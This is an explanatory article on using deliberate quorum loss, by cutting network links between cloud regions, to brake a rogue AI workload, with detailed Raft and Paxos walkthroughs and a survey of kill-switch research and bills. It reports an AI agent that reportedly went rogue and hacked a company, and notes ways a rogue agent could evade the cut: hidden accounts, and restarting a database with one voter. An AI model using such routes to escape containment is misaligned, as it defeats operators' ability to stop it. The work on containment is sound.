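# Quorum loss as a brake on cloud services when regions are cut apart

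## Background: replicated data, majority votes and the idea of cutting regions apart

Large cloud providers keep several copies of important records on separate machines, and many of their databases and coordination services make a change final only after a majority of the copies have stored it. If a network break splits the copies into groups and no group has a majority, no further changes can become final. Engineers call this quorum loss and ordinarily work hard to avoid it.

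An operator might want to cut regions apart if an AI workload, meaning a program built around an AI model and the machines it occupies, is running without authorization in several of a provider's regions at once. The staff control the network but cannot be sure they have found every process. Would cutting the links between the regions stop the workload?

Cutting regions apart would probably stop some of what an AI workload does but leave its running processes alone. Switching off "the computer" is not much of an alternative, because strong AI systems run across many computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that there is no single plug to pull.

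### Regions, zones and the two planes

A region is a provider's cluster of data centres in one area, such as northern Virginia or Ireland. A zone is a separately powered part of a region. *Resilience in Amazon Route 53*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes zones as physically separate but joined by fast, highly redundant networking, so that a customer's database can move its work from a failed zone to a healthy one without interruption.

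Regions are much further apart, and AWS deliberately isolates its regions from one another. When its engineers designed the second region, in Ireland, they considered a single global network in which the storage service S3 would have behaved as one store, with data that could be changed from either side of the Atlantic. They chose isolated regions instead because faults in a global network could spread from region to region and cause very large outages, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018).

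A cut between regions can take away a service's majority only if the service's copies span regions. If all the copies of a database sit in the zones of one region, cutting that region off from the others separates none of them, and the database keeps running.

Engineers call each copy of the data a replica. A partition is a break in the network that stops machines on one side from reaching those on the other, though every machine still has power, memory and a working processor.

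Cloud engineers also divide each service into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane creates, changes and deletes resources, while the data plane does the work those resources exist to do, as AWS's *Data and control planes for zonal shift* explains. AWS builds the control plane to favour consistent data and the data plane to favour availability. In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, the control plane starts new machines, and the running machines are the data plane.

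AWS expects control planes to fail more often than data planes and designs for it. *Static stability*, part of AWS's guide to fault isolation for customers (AWS, 2022), describes the principle of the same name, under which a data plane keeps its existing state and continues working when something it depends on becomes unavailable. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* draws the practical conclusion that the EC2 control plane can fail or be shut off without affecting machines that are already running. This is good for a bank like Capital One, but it is the main difficulty for an operator trying to halt a rogue workload.

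### A bank balance in two places

Suppose an account holds $100, with one replica of the balance in Virginia and one in Ireland. While the link between them works, each replica sends every change to the other. Then the link breaks. A customer withdraws $80 through the Virginia replica, which shows $100, allows the withdrawal and records a new balance of $20. The customer's spouse withdraws $80 through the Irish replica, which also shows $100 and does the same.

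The bank has paid $160 from an account that held $100. When the link comes back, the two replicas agree on a balance of $20, but the true balance is minus $60. If the spouse had withdrawn $50 instead, the replicas would have disagreed, and a simple repair rule such as "keep the latest entry" would have erased one of the withdrawals. This failure is called split brain, in which two parts of one system each act as the sole authority and accept conflicting writes.

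One obvious fix is to put Virginia in charge and have Ireland only follow, but this works only while Ireland receives messages from Virginia. When the messages stop, Ireland cannot tell whether a machine in Virginia has died or a cable has broken. If Ireland takes over whenever messages stop, a broken cable brings the split brain back, but if it never takes over, one dead machine in Virginia freezes the account.

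Majority voting gets out of this without anyone having to tell the two failures apart. Call each replica whose agreement counts a voter, and let a write become final, or commit, only once a quorum of voters has stored it. With *n* voters, the usual quorum is the smallest majority:

*q* = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Two majorities of the same group always add up to more than *n*, so they must have at least one voter in common. A voter cannot be on both sides of a break at once. At most one side can therefore hold a quorum, and the other side has to refuse writes.

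With two replicas, the quorum is two, so any break between Virginia and Ireland freezes the account on both sides. The money is safe but nobody can access it, which is why designers rarely use only two replicas. With a third replica in Oregon, the quorum is still two. If Ireland loses contact with the other regions, Virginia and Oregon can commit the first $80 withdrawal. The spouse's request in Ireland gets one of three votes and fails. After the repair, Ireland copies the missing entry and correctly shows $20. Every later quorum will include a replica that recorded the withdrawal, because any two of the three replicas include Virginia or Oregon.

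If an operator cuts all three regions off from one another, each has only one of the two votes needed, so no withdrawal goes through anywhere. The records stay intact and consistent but cannot change. This condition, in which no connected set of voters is large enough to act, is called quorum loss, and the operator would be trying to cause it deliberately. The attempt could easily fall short. If the operator isolates only Ireland, or overlooks one working path between Virginia and Oregon, two voters can still commit writes.

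A real service keeps a long, ordered log of writes instead of the single number in the bank example. The voters that agree on a log form a consensus group, and they use a protocol such as Paxos or Raft to reach agreement.

### Where the idea of emergency disconnection comes from

Proposals to cut networks in response to a rogue AI come mostly from people who study loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's authority. The most detailed technical treatment is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organization RAND. It examines three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, using specialized AI tools to hunt the rogue system or crowd it out, and shutting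 down the internet.

Vermeer considered several ways to shut the internet down and found serious problems with each. If the largest backbone networks all withdrew the routes they advertise to other networks, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but someone would have to control almost all of those companies at once, and many are outside the United States. The 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, look easier to reach because 12 organizations run them and nine of those are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, but it would not stop all of it, partly because large content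 companies own private links, and some own undersea cables, that bypass the public exchanges.

Where a provider joins its regions over its own private fibre, a shutdown of the public internet might not separate them. But the provider can disconnect that fibre itself, without persuading a dozen foreign companies to help. Cutting one provider's regions apart is a much smaller undertaking than anything Vermeer assessed. He left network segmentation out of the study as too localized, though he said the localized measures were likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy.

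Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, deals more directly with the cloud. He sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 responses stay within a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down particular computing clusters or whole cloud regions, and cutting network connections selectively or broadly. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as power across wide areas, which he expects to have catastrophic consequences. A deliberate partition between regions would fall in Class 1. Gruetzemacher notes that Class 1 responses require the AI to depend on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated AI may have spread to consumer devices. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating shutdown as fairly straightforward for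 an AI confined to data centres and possibly infeasible for one that has spread widely beyond them.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options for responding to a rogue AI as a ladder of six rungs, from monitoring at the bottom to disconnection from the electrical grid at the top. Network disconnection appears on two rungs, which differ in who does the disconnecting. On the second rung, the developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system and revokes its credentials, which can fail if the AI holds accounts that no human knows about. On the fifth, the government compels internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords to disconnect it. The paper is pessimistic about compulsion, because an order would have to reach many private parties, the legal powers are untested or badly suited, and any missed path is a problem. A willing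 provider that cuts its own regions apart avoids most of the legal trouble but could still miss a path, and in a three-region group one missed path is enough to restore a majority.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also lists network cuts among the available switches, from blocking one address to breaking the connections among many. It recommends that officials look for the least disruptive measure that halts the incident. A cut between regions is hard to justify by that standard, because every other customer whose data spans those regions would lose service too.

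Legislators have mostly targeted the machines rather than the links between regions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Days later, two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, announced a bill (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's inference (the computation by which it produces output), cut off users' access to it and shut it down. It contains nothing about separating regions. In late November Lieu still wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

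In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems inside them (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Hale reported in September that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch (*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

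The researchers who favour cutting links want to keep an AI from spreading, coordinating its copies or reaching new victims. Their argument does not depend on databases losing their majorities. The idea that quorum loss would act as a brake is an inference from distributed-systems engineering and needs testing against how real cloud services behave.

### What "stop" can mean

The unauthorized workload might be an AI agent on 200 rented machines spread over three regions. It keeps its task list in a database with one voter in each region. If the operator cuts all three regions apart, the database loses its quorum.

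The most direct result of quorum loss is that the group accepts no new writes, so the agent's copies can no longer add tasks to the shared list, claim them or mark them as finished. That could disrupt a workload that depends on close coordination, but it would barely affect one whose copies work alone. A machine can still write to its own memory and disk, and has lost only the ability to commit changes to that group.

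Stopping the agent from getting new resources is a separate condition, and cutting the regions apart does not guarantee it. To rent a 201st machine, the agent needs the provider's control plane to record the request. If those records belong to a consensus group that spans the three regions, the same cut blocks the request. If each region keeps its own records, with all the voters in its own zones, each region can keep starting machines for anyone with valid credentials, including the agent. In that case, the operator would have to block the account or shut off the control plane separately.

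"No computation" means that the 200 machines stop running the agent's code. Losing a quorum does not by itself cause this. A model already loaded into memory can keep producing output without a response from any database, unless its software waits for a write to finish or quits when one fails.

People who say they want to stop a rogue AI may mean different things. The US House of Representatives bill requires companies to be able to stop inference, which means ending computation. Gruetzemacher asks for less at the containment stage, where an AI may survive as long as it cannot operate freely, but he warns that lifting containment before someone has removed the AI puts everyone back where they started. Vermeer likewise expects an internet shutdown to contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it. A cut between regions might help contain a rogue AI and still fail completely to end its computation.

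To stop the running programs, someone has to kill the processes or cut the power, and cutting the power is harder than it looks. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup supplies.

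## What a Paxos or Raft group does when the network splits

Suppose five voters, instead of three, hold the rogue agent's task list. Voters A and B are in Virginia, C and D are in Ireland, and E is in Oregon. The five use Raft to agree on their log, and any three of them make a quorum. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed Raft to be easier to follow than the older Paxos (*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, 2014). When they taught both protocols to 43 students, 33 scored higher on the Raft questions than on the Paxos ones.

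### One write in a healthy group

In Raft, one voter at a time is the leader and the rest are followers. All writes go through the leader. A follower that receives a request from a client (here, one of the agent's machines) redirects the client to the leader. The leader sends regular messages called heartbeats, and the followers do not try to replace it as long as these arrive.

Raft divides time into numbered terms. Each term begins with an election and has at most one leader. Suppose A is the leader in term 3, the log has seven entries, and machine 12 of the agent's 200 sends a request to claim task 41.

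1. A adds the request to its own log as entry 8 and labels it with term 3.
2. A sends entry 8 to the other four voters at once, along with the position and term of entry 7.
3. Each follower checks that its own entry 7 has the same term. If so, it writes entry 8 to disk and replies. If not, it refuses, and A works backwards until it finds a point where the two logs agree.
4. When B and C have replied, three voters have the entry, counting A. A commits it, updates the task list and tells machine 12 that the claim succeeded.
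5. A's later messages include the number of the last committed entry, and the followers update their own copies of the list to match.

Machine 12 may get its answer before D and E have received entry 8. Two slow voters out of five do not delay a write. But Virginia has only two voters, so A always needs a reply from Ireland or Oregon, and every write depends on a link between regions.

### Both sides of a cut

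Now the operator cuts Virginia off from the other two regions, just after C's reply reaches A and before D and E receive entry 8. Ireland and Oregon can still reach each other.

In Virginia, A is still the leader in term 3 and B still receives its heartbeats. Machine 12 asks to claim task 42. A adds the request to its log as entry 9 and B stores a copy, which makes two of the three copies needed. A keeps resending the entry to C, D and E, but none of them replies, so machine 12 gets no answer.

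The heartbeats have stopped in Ireland and Oregon. Each follower waits for a randomly chosen period, the election timeout, and then stands for election. Suppose D's timeout ends first. D moves to term 4, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. A voter may vote only once in a term and must refuse any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the later term or, if the terms are equal, the longer one. E's log ends at entry 7, like D's, so E votes for D. C has entry 8 and refuses, so D loses with two votes.

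C's timeout ends next, so it moves to term 5, and D and E vote for it. As leader, C sends them the missing entry 8 and then a blank entry 9, which new leaders add to mark the start of their term. C, D and E all store both entries. When machine 150, in Ireland, claims task 42, C commits the claim as entry 10 and replies. The agent can no longer use its task list in Virginia, but the list works again everywhere else after a short pause.

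The operator would also have to cut the link between Ireland and Oregon. The three regions would then have two, two and one voters, and none could elect a leader or commit anything.

If only Virginia was cut off and its links come back while A is still in term 3, C's first message carries a higher term, so A becomes a follower. C then finds the last entry where their logs match. This is entry 8, because A has no entry 10 and its entry 9 comes from term 3 instead of term 5. A deletes its entry 9 and copies C's entries 9 and 10. B does the same.

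| Log | Entry 8 | Entry 9 | Entry 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B during the cut | Machine 12 claims task 41 (term 3, committed) | Machine 12 claims task 42 (term 3, uncommitted) | None |
| C, D and E during the cut | Machine 12 claims task 41 (term 3, committed) | Blank (term 5, committed) | Machine 150 claims task 42 (term 5, committed) |
| All five after reconnection | Machine 12 claims task 41 | Blank | Machine 150 claims task 42 |

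Deleting A's entry 9 breaks no promise, because A never told machine 12 that it had task 42.

### Why two sides can never both commit

As in the bank example, safety depends on any two majorities sharing a voter. If *P* and *Q* are majorities of the same *n* voters, each has at least *q* members (the quorum) and together they include at most *n*, so the number they share is

|*P* ∩ *Q*| = |*P*| + |*Q*| − |*P* ∪ *Q*| ≥ 2*q* − *n* ≥ 1

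The last step holds because *q* is more than half of *n*. With five voters, two groups of three share at least 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 voter. (Other quorum sizes can work too, as long as the quorums still overlap in the right way.)

Raft's rules on terms and elections prevent a voter shared by two majorities from helping to elect a leader that lacks a committed entry. They also prevent it from storing entries for the old leader after voting for a new one. Ongaro and Ousterhout prove this by contradiction. Without these rules, the overlap between majorities would not protect committed entries.

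Suppose a leader commits an entry in term *T*, and let *U* be the first later term whose leader does not have that entry. A majority of servers stored the entry and a majority elected the leader of term *U*, so at least one server did both. That server must have stored the entry before voting, because voting moved it to term *U*, after which it would have rejected a message from term *T*. It still had the entry when it voted, since every leader between *T* and *U* also had the entry and would not have overwritten it.

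The voter accepted the new leader's log as at least as up to date as its own. If both logs ended in the same term, the new leader's log was at least as long as the voter's and contained everything in it. If the new leader's log ended in a later term, an earlier leader that had the committed entry created that last entry. A follower accepts an entry only if its log matches the leader's up to that point, so the new leader must also have the committed entry. Both cases contradict the assumption that the leader of term *U* lacked the entry. In the example, C was the shared voter, and its refusal stopped D from winning without entry 8.

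In Raft, an entry can be overwritten even after a majority of voters have stored it. Suppose a group has five voters, and the leader in term 2 stores an entry on itself and one follower, then crashes. Another voter wins term 3, writes a different entry only to its own disk, and crashes too. The first leader restarts, wins term 4 and copies its old entry to a third voter. Three voters now have the old entry. If the first leader crashes again, the leader from term 3 can return, win because its last entry has the later term, and overwrite the old entry. A Raft leader therefore counts copies to commit an entry only if the entry is from its own term. Once such an entry commits, all earlier entries in the log commit too.

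A and B cannot regain a quorum by voting to shrink the group to themselves. A membership change is itself a log entry, and in Ongaro and Ousterhout's design it needs a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one. A and B have only two of the old group's five votes, one short of a majority.

Ongaro and Ousterhout wrote a formal specification of Raft and a proof of its safety, though a computer checked only part of the proof. The software-testing company Antithesis points out that the specification covers the core protocol but omits operations that working systems need, such as replacing a replica.

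### The same cut under Paxos

Lamport published Paxos earlier, in *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), which presents it as the rules of a parliament on a Greek island whose members kept wandering off. Google's lock service Chubby and its database Spanner both use Paxos.

Basic Paxos chooses a single value, such as the contents of entry 9 in a log, and a system with a log repeats the process for each entry. Any machine may act as a proposer, and the voters are called acceptors. A proposer gives each attempt a ballot number that no other proposer uses. Ballot numbers serve much the same purpose as terms in Raft.

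In the prepare phase, the proposer sends its ballot number to the acceptors. An acceptor that has not already promised a higher ballot promises not to accept any proposal with a lower number. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted, if any.

When a majority has promised, the accept phase begins. If any acceptor reported an earlier proposal, the proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported. Otherwise it can propose its own. Each acceptor accepts the proposal unless it has since promised a higher ballot. The value is final once a majority has accepted it in the same ballot.

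Under Paxos, A proposes machine 12's claim as entry 9 with ballot 3, but the network splits after only A and B have accepted it. In Ireland, C starts ballot 4, and C, D and E all promise. Because none of them has accepted anything for entry 9, C can propose machine 150's claim. All three accept it, so it is final.

When the links return, C, D and E reject any remaining messages from ballot 3. A has to start again with a higher ballot, say 5, and get promises from a majority. Any majority includes at least one of C, D and E, which will report machine 150's claim from ballot 4. A's own proposal came from ballot 3, so A must drop it and propose machine 150's claim instead.

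Both protocols rely on the overlap between any two majorities. In Raft, this overlap prevents an out-of-date server from winning an election. In Paxos, an out-of-date proposer can go ahead, but it must adopt any value already chosen, which it learns from the replies in the prepare phase. Working systems usually add a leader to Paxos to avoid repeating the prepare phase for every entry.

A particular cloud service may not behave as the textbook protocol does. Ongaro and Ousterhout observed that practical systems "bear little resemblance to Paxos", and that Google had not published the algorithms of Chubby and Spanner in detail.

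### Making the old leader step down

In the example, A went on acting as leader after it had lost its majority. The 2014 paper has no rule against this, and Raft developers have disagreed about what should happen. On a Raft mailing list, mlj (2025), in *When does a Leader realise that (all of) it's Followers are gone?*, asked about a leader whose followers have all failed. One reply was that the leader steps down after an election timeout, and another was that it keeps broadcasting messages that no one receives. Months later a third developer found the answer in Ongaro's doctoral dissertation on Raft (Ongaro (2014), *Consensus*): a leader steps down if an election timeout passes without a successful round of heartbeats to a majority. Otherwise it could delay a client's request forever while a working leader was available elsewhere.

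Programmers call this rule check-quorum. It is an option in the Raft library behind etcd, CockroachDB and many other systems (pkg.go.dev's *Raft library* (2025)). Leaders in etcd use the rule. etcd is a small replicated database where Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, keeps its records.

Check-quorum ends A's leadership. A and B then try to elect a leader and fail, because they have only two votes between them. Check-quorum does not make the data safer, since A already could not commit anything.

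Each of those failed elections raises the voter's term. With etcd's default settings, an isolated voter would stand for election about every 1.5 seconds, or roughly 2,400 times an hour. When the links came back, its higher term would force the healthy leader to step down, and the whole group would stop for another election, which the returning voter could not win if its log had fallen behind.

Pre-vote prevents this. Before raising its term, a voter asks the others whether they would vote for it, which Apache Kafka's *KIP-996* describes as canvassing. Voters that still hear from a working leader say no. Unless a majority says yes, the voter that asked keeps its current term and tries again later.

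Pre-vote can itself stall a group if the leader does not also check for a quorum. Suppose E has crashed and leader A can reach only B, while B, C and D can all reach one another. C and D try to start an election, but B rejects their pre-vote requests because it still receives A's heartbeats. A cannot commit with two voters, and C and D cannot win with two votes, so the group stalls even though B, C and D could run it. With check-quorum, A steps down and stops sending heartbeats, so B can support a new leader. An operator who saw such a group stop after an incomplete cut might wrongly conclude that the cut had worked.

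### How many seconds until the minority stops

New commits in Virginia stop almost at once. A can finish only the writes whose third reply was already on its way when the links broke, which it does within a fraction of a second. A stays leader a little longer, and how long depends on the election timeout.

Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend a random election timeout of 150 to 300 milliseconds. They chose it after repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server group and timing how long the others took to replace it. When every server had the same timeout, they tended to start elections at the same time and split the vote, and elections consistently took more than 10 seconds. Adding 5 milliseconds of randomness cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With 50 milliseconds of randomness, the longest time without a leader in 1,000 trials was 513 milliseconds. Sending a message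 to every server in that group and getting replies took about 15 milliseconds, so regions an ocean apart need longer timeouts.

etcd's *Tuning* gives a default heartbeat interval of 100 milliseconds and a default election timeout of 1,000 milliseconds. Once per election timeout, an etcd leader checks whether a majority has replied since the previous check, and steps down if not. When a cut separates the leader from the majority, replies that arrived before the cut can still let it pass the next check, so it steps down at the one after. This takes about one second if the cut comes just before a check, and almost two seconds if it comes soon after one, when a majority has already replied again.

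Those defaults are meant for a local network. For groups that span longer distances, etcd's guidance is to set the election timeout to at least ten times the round-trip time between voters. The guidance lists 130 milliseconds as a reasonable round trip for the continental United States and 350 to 400 milliseconds between the United States and Japan. Some operators raise the timeouts just to tolerate slow disks and networks. For example, OpenDev's *Increase etcd timeouts (#227)* sets the election timeout to five seconds in a shared configuration file.

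| etcd group | Election timeout | Old leader steps down after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1 second | About 1 to 2 seconds |
| Across the continental United States, shortest advised | 1.3 seconds | About 1.3 to 2.6 seconds |
| United States and Japan, shortest advised | 4 seconds | About 4 to 8 seconds |
| OpenDev's configuration | 5 seconds | About 5 to 10 seconds |
| Longest that etcd allows | 50 seconds | About 50 to 100 seconds |

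A side that still has a majority recovers on a similar schedule. By default, etcd's followers wait a random one to two seconds before standing for election, and a failed first attempt, like D's, adds to the delay. There may briefly be two leaders, A in term 3 and C in term 5, but only C can commit.

### What the agent's machines see

Machine 12 gets no reply to its request. Eventually its software reports a timeout, which doesn't show whether the claim on task 42 failed. The request may never have reached A, A may have stored it without being able to commit it, or A may have committed it and lost contact with machine 12 before replying. According to the documentation for etcd's Raft library, a proposed write may never commit, and programmers may have to propose it again. If the first attempt did succeed, a retry can repeat the work, so careful systems number each request and ignore duplicates.

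After a cut that leaves no quorum anywhere, a write that timed out can still succeed much later. Suppose the operator separates all three regions while entry 9 is stored only on A and B. No region can elect a new leader, so no later entry replaces it. When the links return, A and B have the longest logs. If either wins the election, it will copy entry 9 to the others and commit it, and machine 12 will own task 42, hours after requesting it. If C wins with votes from D and E, entry 9 disappears. The operator cannot predict which will happen. Few writes should be in this state, because A accepts new ones only until it steps down, and the library drops writes that reach a voter standing for election.

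Reads can stop too. A still has a full copy of the task list, but it may be out of date if C is committing changes elsewhere. By default, a Raft leader therefore exchanges heartbeats with a majority before it answers a read, which A cannot do once the network is cut. Some systems let a leader answer from its own copy for a limited time under a lease, which relies on the machines' clocks.

No voter can see the whole group, so an operator has to test whether it has stopped. One developer in the mailing-list discussion has a program that tries to commit a harmless transaction every five seconds and treats the group as healthy if the commit succeeds in time. An operator could run the same test from each region after a cut, and a success in any region would mean that some side still had a quorum.

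### Why these protocols give up progress first

Even without a cut, no protocol can guarantee that a group will reach a decision. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proved this for asynchronous systems, in which messages can take any length of time to arrive. If even one process may fail, every protocol that never gives conflicting answers has a possible run in which it never finishes.

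A voter cannot tell whether another voter has crashed or is only slow. The proof assumes an opponent who cannot destroy messages but decides when each one arrives. If the voters must agree on 0 or 1, their possible starting positions can be listed from every voter preferring 0 to every voter preferring 1, with one voter's preference changing at each step. The first position must lead to 0 and the last to 1, so somewhere in the list the outcome changes between two neighbours that differ in a single voter. If that voter stays silent, the others cannot tell which of the two positions they are in, so at least one of the two must leave both outcomes possible. Fischer and colleagues show that from there the opponent can keep both outcomes possible forever, even while eventually delivering every message.

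A Paxos group can fail to make progress when two proposers keep interrupting each other. The first gets its promises, the second sends a higher ballot number before the first can finish, and then the first does the same to the second. *Pre-voting in distributed consensus* (2017) says that a Paxos system must balance the number of prepare messages it sends, because with too few it can get stuck and with too many its proposers can keep interrupting each other. Raft's random timeouts make an endless run of split votes very unlikely, but not impossible. In practice, Raft makes steady progress when messages take much less time to arrive than the election timeout and servers run for much longer than that timeout between failures.

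When the operator separates all three regions, the agent's task list stops because no region has three voters. The impossibility result doesn't explain this stop, since it concerns networks where every message eventually arrives, and a cut link delivers nothing.

The result still forces designers to choose what to give up when messages are late. The Paper Trail's *Consensus Protocols* (2009) describes Paxos as sacrificing termination for correctness, and Raft does the same. Ongaro and Ousterhout say that faulty clocks and extreme delays can at worst make a Raft group unavailable. A stalled group can resume when the links return, but if a bank has paid out the same money twice, repairing the log won't undo the second payment.

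Two of the five voters cannot commit a write by waiting, retrying or changing their clocks. But this assumes that the voters follow the protocol. If the agent runs the database on machines it controls, it can take the copy of the task list on B's disk and start a new group with B as the only voter, so that B's vote alone is a majority.

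## Counting votes to find which cuts stop writes

The five voters holding the rogue agent's task list stopped accepting writes only when the operator separated all three regions. If three of the five had been in Virginia, even that cut would not have stopped writes, because those three would still have formed a majority. An operator who knows where every voter is can work out beforehand whether a cut will stop writes.

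A cut divides the voters into parts. Voters in the same part can reach each other, and voters in different parts cannot. A group of *n* voters that decides by majority stops writing everywhere only if

size of the largest part < ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1

For five voters the right-hand side is three, so writes stop only if every part has two voters or fewer. A voter whose machine is off still counts towards *n* but adds nothing to any part. The test assumes that nobody changes the list of voters during the cut.

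### Why cutting a group in two usually fails

Most groups have an odd number of voters, 2*k* + 1, so a quorum is *k* + 1. If the operator cuts such a group into two parts, one part always has a quorum and keeps writing. Two parts without a quorum would have at most *k* voters each, or 2*k* in total, which is one short of the whole group. Stopping all writes in the group therefore requires splitting it into at least three parts.

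An even-sized group cannot write if a cut splits it in half. Six voters need a quorum of four, so a cut that leaves three on each side stops writes on both. If the cut leaves four on one side and two on the other, the side with four can still write. Designers seldom choose six voters anyway, because a group of six can lose only two voters and still write, the same number as a group of five.

If a network cut leaves enough votes for writes to continue, the operator can also switch off a machine. Isolating Virginia leaves C, D and E, exactly the three votes needed. If the operator then powers off E's machine in Oregon, only C and D can vote and the list stops accepting writes, although the link between Ireland and Oregon still works. This is quicker than a second network cut if the provider knows which machine holds the voter.

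### What counts as being connected

A group can be unable to write even when the surviving links connect all its members, because a leader needs direct replies from enough followers to make a majority. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) describes a group of five in which A, B, C and D lose contact with one another but can all still reach E. A can collect only two votes, its own and E's, and the same is true of B, C and D. Only E can reach a majority, so the group can write only if E leads it.

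In a group like this, the operator has to check, for each voter, whether it could lead and exchange messages with enough others to make a quorum. In Google's Spanner, for example, a witness votes on writes but cannot become the leader, according to Google Cloud. A five-voter group with a witness in E's position would therefore stop accepting writes, even though E could still reach every other voter.

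Traffic routes also matter. If the provider's routers can send Virginia's messages to Ireland through Oregon, cutting the direct link between Virginia and Ireland slows the voters down a little but doesn't separate them.

### Two voters, two voters and one

The agent's task list has two voters in Virginia, two in Ireland and one in Oregon, a layout written as 2-2-1. Three links join the regions, and each can be up or down, which gives eight possible states.

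When one link is down, the region not on that link can still reach both of the others. If the broken link is the one between Virginia and Ireland, either A and B or C and D can form a majority with E. When two links are down, one region is alone and the other two have three or four voters between them. Every part falls below three voters only when all three links are down, so the agent can still claim tasks somewhere in seven of the eight possible states.

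Several commercial databases use this layout. According to Google Cloud's *Instance configurations*, the standard multi-region versions of Spanner have five voters: two in each of two main regions and one in a third. The nam3 configuration, for example, has two in Northern Virginia, two in South Carolina and a witness in Iowa. Isolating Northern Virginia, where the leader normally is, leaves three voters that can elect another leader in South Carolina. The operator has to separate all three regions from one another to stop writes to nam3.

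CockroachDB, a database from Cockroach Labs, uses the same numbers if a customer asks it to survive the loss of a region. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Region Survival Goals* explains that in a cluster with three regions, this setting raises the number of replicas from three to five and spreads them 2-2-1. Writes are then slower, since each one has to wait for an answer from another region.

Spanner's voting regions are usually less than a thousand miles apart, because a write cannot finish until enough of them have replied. None of Spanner's predefined configurations has voters on more than one continent, so an operator trying to stop writes would have to cut links within a continent. Google offers two configurations that cover three continents, and in both, every voter is in the United States. One has two voters in Iowa, two in Oklahoma and a witness in South Carolina. Its replicas in Belgium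 and Taiwan only serve reads, so cutting every cable across the Atlantic and the Pacific would not stop writes to it.

### One voter in each of three regions

Amazon's database service DynamoDB has an optional mode for tables that must give the same answer in every region. Such a table occupies exactly three regions, and a write succeeds only after at least one other region has stored it, according to AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work*. By default, DynamoDB copies a change to other regions only after the write succeeds, so no vote takes place. In the optional mode, votes work as they do for the three-region bank account, so the operator has to separate all three regions to stop every write.

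These tables also cannot span continents. A customer must choose all three regions from AWS's list for the United States, Europe or Asia. The American list contains only Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, so an operator could stop every American table of this type by cutting the three links between those regions.

Aurora DSQL, a newer AWS database, has two full regions and a third that keeps only a log of changes. In *DSQL Vignette*, Brooker (2024), an engineer, describes what happens when one region drops out. If the log-only region is lost, customers notice nothing except slightly slower commits in some configurations. If a full region is lost, the database stops reads and writes there and continues in the other. Normally any two of the three regions can approve a write, but after one is lost both remaining regions must approve it, so cutting the link between them would stop the database.

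### Layouts that a regional cut cannot stop

With three voters in Virginia, one in Ireland and one in Oregon, Virginia has a majority on its own. If the operator cuts Virginia off from everywhere else, writes stop in Ireland and Oregon, but Virginia keeps committing them, so the agent's machines there could keep writing.

A customer of TiDB, a database made by PingCAP, can request a similar arrangement with a setting called MAJORITY_IN_PRIMARY. PingCAP's *Placement Rules in SQL* shows the setting applied to five replicas across three regions, with three replicas in the primary region and two in the others. PingCAP offers it for speed, since the leader can commit without waiting for a distant region, and warns that the database will not fail over automatically if the primary region goes down. Shutting off the primary region would therefore stop writes, but isolating it would not, because its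 three replicas would still form a majority.

The most common arrangement may be simpler, with all the voters in one region. Spanner's regional configurations put three voters in three zones of one region, and any two of them can commit a write. By default, CockroachDB protects a database against losing a zone, not a region, and puts all three voters in the database's home region, according to Cockroach Labs' *When to use zone vs region survival goals*. Other regions get non-voting copies. To stop writes, the operator would have to cut the zones apart or stop two of the three machines.

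Spanner's dual-region configurations have six voters, three in each of two regions, such as Sydney and Melbourne. A majority is four votes, but Google also requires at least two from each region. A single cut between Sydney and Melbourne therefore stops writes on both sides until someone, or Google's automation, switches the database to one region.

| Voters in each region | Documented example | One region isolated | All regions separated |
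|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Spanner regional; CockroachDB default | Writes continue | Writes continue |
| 3-1-1 | TiDB with a majority in the primary region | Writes continue | Writes continue in the primary region |
| 2-2-1 | Spanner multi-region; CockroachDB set to survive a region's loss | Writes continue in the other two | Writes stop |
| 1-1-1 | DynamoDB's strongly consistent tables; Aurora DSQL | Writes continue in the other two | Writes stop |
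| 3-3 | Spanner dual-region | Writes stop until failover | The same |

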